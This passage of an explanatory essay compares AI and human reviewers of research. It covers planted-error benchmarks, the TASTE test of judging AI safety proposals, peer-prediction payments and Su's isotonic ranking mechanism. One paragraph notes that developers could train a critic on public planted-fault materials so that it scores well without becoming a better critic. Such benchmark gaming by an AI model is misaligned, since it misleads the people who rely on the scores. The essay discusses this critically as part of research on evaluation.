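*Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Both judges and the winning model come from Anthropic, but a fixed key leaves much less room for a judge's taste than asking which review is better overall. Average reviewing times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

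The AI's lead over human reviewers is too large for small flaws in the marking to explain. But those reviewers were volunteers who reviewed for a journal nearly two decades ago, and an editor can't tell from high recall how many false complaints came with it. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the set-up has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. A critic can check a clinical trial report against the well-known rules that trials must follow, on matters such as randomisation and ethical approval, but has no such list for a laboratory study of an unfamiliar protein.

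### Planted faults and natural ones

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reviewing systems on both kinds of fault. For the planted kind, a language model mapped each of 257 conference papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods. The researchers then had passages rewritten to contradict the rest of the paper, which produced 1,164 contradictions. A contradiction of a main claim has a distance of 0. One that affects only a detail several links from any main claim has a higher distance and should matter less.

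Each system wrote four reviews, and the researchers counted a contradiction as found if at least one review identified it. Their own system, which reads a paper three times before it writes the review, found over 70% of the contradictions at distance 0, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of this lead came from a better underlying model. One rival system improved considerably when the researchers gave it the same model, but it stayed well behind.

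They then tested the systems on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of an error. Their system found the stated error in 16% of cases, or 26% if similar complaints also counted. The other systems found it in 2% to 9% of cases by the stricter standard.

Some of the drop reflects the choice of papers. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems had been built for machine learning. Withdrawal notices can also be too vague to match to a review. One gave only a flawed lemma as the reason, and the judge rejected a review that had questioned that lemma's proof. Errors that lead to withdrawal have also usually escaped the authors and their early readers, so they are probably harder to find than most natural errors.

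Planted errors can also be too easy to find. When people read 50 of the contradictions, they thought that 34% didn't follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences, which could give them away, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A bigger problem is that anyone can find a contradiction by comparing two parts of the paper. That wouldn't reveal the flaw in the tutoring study, because the paper openly states that the schools volunteered, and a critic has to work out why this matters.

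At the other extreme, some planted faults hardly matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes "affect" in place of "effect" and a broken cross-reference among its planted faults. Catching these is useful in copy editing, but if they count as much as a fatal flaw in the analysis, a critic can score well by proofreading. Teo and colleagues avoid this by reporting results separately for each distance.

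Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so researchers can't easily weight their tests to match. Litvak considers estimating this from the critics' own reports. If a critic catches 10% of the planted errors of some kind and reports five such errors in a batch of real papers, the papers probably contain about 50. The method fails for errors that no critic can find, such as Litvak's seven omissions, and it assumes that all five reports are correct.

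Human referees, at least, don't seem to find natural faults much more easily than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. That is somewhat below the 29% to 33% of planted faults that referees found in Schroter's test, though looking for missing details is different from looking for faulty methods.

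Developers can also train a critic to do well on a planted-fault test without making it a better critic overall. A critic trained on inserted contradictions may become excellent at finding contradictions and no better at anything else. Litvak made all the test materials public and accepts that this ends the test's usefulness, since developers could train on them. Other researchers would have to plant new errors in new papers.

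### Faults that nobody can plant

The AAAI-26 benchmark used planted faults, such as a deleted key citation or an exaggerated claim, to test whether a critic can judge a paper's significance. But changing a few sentences can't make an important discovery trivial, so researchers have to rely on expert opinion to test whether a critic recognises good ideas.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, did this for AI safety research proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them were assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

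The researchers' initial scores were almost useless as an answer key, because when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only pairs with scores at least two points apart. They estimate that another expert would agree with the key 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

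The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the key 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance and most other models were indistinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests evidently doesn't automatically make a model good at judging proposals.

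Part of the problem was that the models focused on a proxy, how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though Baig and colleagues had told both the researchers and the models not to. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions correctly. Its overall score of 60% implies that it judged only around a quarter of the other 18 pairs correctly, where both proposals answered the same question. Without the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order.

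The human figure applies only to pairs on which one expert was confident and saw a large difference. It measures agreement between experts, not whether the preferred research would have turned out better. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A model that disagreed with the key might occasionally be right, but nobody could tell without carrying out the research.

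### Paying for honest reports when nobody knows the answer

Conferences and marketplaces mostly judge work without a known correct assessment to check critics against. They could still compare critics' reports with each other, but rewarding agreement would encourage critics to soften their criticism.

Suppose that 80% of papers are sound. A referee who reads a sound paper thinks it is sound 90% of the time. Faults are easy to miss, so a referee who reads a faulty paper still thinks it is sound 40% of the time. If a referee thinks a paper is flawed, the chance that it is sound is, by Bayes' rule, (0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%. The chance that a colleague will think it sound is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60%. If the conference rewards referees for agreeing with each other, the referee should call the paper sound.

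Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) solved this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with a method called *peer prediction*. The organiser turns each report into a forecast of what a colleague will report, and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. In the example, a referee who finds the paper sound should expect a colleague to do the same 85% of the time. So a report of "sound" becomes a forecast of 85% and a report of "flawed" becomes a forecast of 60%. If p is the forecast, and x is 1 when the colleague reports "sound" and 0 otherwise, the referee receives

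1 − (x − p)².

If the true chance of x = 1 is q, the expected payment is 1 − q(1 − q) − (q − p)². The referee controls only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. The table shows the expected payments when the colleague is honest.

| The referee's real impression | Chance that the colleague reports "sound" | Payment for reporting "sound" | Payment for reporting "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
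| Sound | 85% | 0.873 | 0.810 |
| Flawed | 60% | 0.698 | 0.760 |

An honest report earns more in both rows, even though a referee who reports a flaw expects to be contradicted. The advantage is only 0.0625, but the organiser can multiply all the payments. If the awkwardness of reporting a flaw is as bad for a referee as losing 5 units of payment, multiplying the payments by more than 80 makes honesty worthwhile.

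Getting referees to read the paper in the first place is more expensive. A referee who reads carefully and reports honestly earns 0.85 on average, while one who calls every paper sound without reading it earns 0.8375. If referees value the effort of reading at 5 units of payment, the organiser must multiply the payments by more than 400 to make reading worthwhile.

The method also assumes that the other referees are honest. If all the referees call every paper sound, reporting "sound" earns a referee 0.9775 and reporting "flawed" earns 0.84, so nobody gains by changing. Calling every paper flawed is stable in the same way, though it earns only 0.64. Economists call such arrangements *uninformative equilibria* because the reports don't depend on the papers. Calling everything sound earns more than honesty and requires no reading, so referees have good reason to settle on it.

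Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a way around this in 2013. Each referee reviews several papers. Their pay rises with how often their reports on the same paper agree and falls with how often their reports on different papers agree. Referees who always write "sound" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. In the example, honest referees agree about the same paper 76% of the time and about different papers 68% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.08.

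But referees can also agree about something easier to see than quality. If they all approve papers by famous authors and reject the rest, their reports will match on any one paper and vary from paper to paper. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that peer prediction can't avoid this problem when critics can coordinate on signals that are easy to observe. They found that it was often better to check a few reports against a trusted answer and pay a flat fee for the others.

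Planted faults could supply the trusted answers. Suppose a conference plants an obvious fault in one paper in ten, and careful reading raises the chance of finding it from zero to 60%. A bonus of 84 units for finding the fault would then outweigh 5 units of effort, since the expected gain from reading carefully is 0.1 × 0.6 × 84, or just over 5. The conference would also have to penalize false alarms, or referees would object to everything to win the bonus. Unpaid referees might also resent spending a tenth of their time on doctored papers.

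### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors know their own work better than referees do but have a reason to exaggerate its quality. Under Weijie Su's *isotonic mechanism*, from *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), authors with several submissions rank them from best to worst, which leaves less room for exaggeration. The conference then replaces the referees' scores with the set of scores that follows the author's ranking and has the smallest total squared difference from the originals.

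Suppose an author's two papers deserve a 7 and a 5, but the referees give them a 5 and a 6. The author truthfully ranks the first paper higher. The referees' scores contradict that ranking, so the mechanism replaces both scores with their average, 5.5. The total squared error falls from 5 to 2.5.

Su proves that authors do best on average by ranking their papers truthfully, assuming they know the true order and referees' errors don't systematically favour particular papers. The proof also assumes that an author's benefit is a sum over papers in which each additional point of score is worth at least as much as the one before. A false ranking tends to conflict with the scores more often than a true one, so it causes more averaging, and authors who gain most from very high scores don't want their best paper averaged with their worst.

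The last assumption is doubtful at a conference that accepts every paper above a cut-off score. Suppose an author submits two papers that deserve an 8 and a 4, the referees score both correctly, and the cut-off is 5.5. An honest ranking gets one paper accepted, but if the author reverses the ranking, both papers receive a 6 and are accepted. The mechanism is therefore safer for choosing prizewinners, where a very high score is worth a lot, than for deciding which borderline papers to accept.

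*Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) reports that 4,505 authors submitted at least two papers to ICML 2023 and that 1,331 of them ranked their submissions. The researchers excluded 60 authors who ranked all their papers joint first. Review scores adjusted using the rankings were consistently more accurate than the original scores.

"Accurate" has a narrow meaning here, since nobody knows the papers' true quality. The researchers compared the scores with estimates of the average score referees would give each paper. The mechanism therefore helps to predict what more referees would have thought, including any tastes they share. Authors also knew that the conference wouldn't use their rankings in its decisions, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would stay honest if their rankings affected acceptance.

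Even honest authors may not know the true order. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) found that 30.7% of pairs of co-authors made inconsistent comparisons between their joint papers. The share was 26.1% even for submissions whose review scores differed substantially. When two co-authors rank the same papers in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong. A conference would also have to decide whose ranking to use, and the mechanism doesn't help an author with only one paper.
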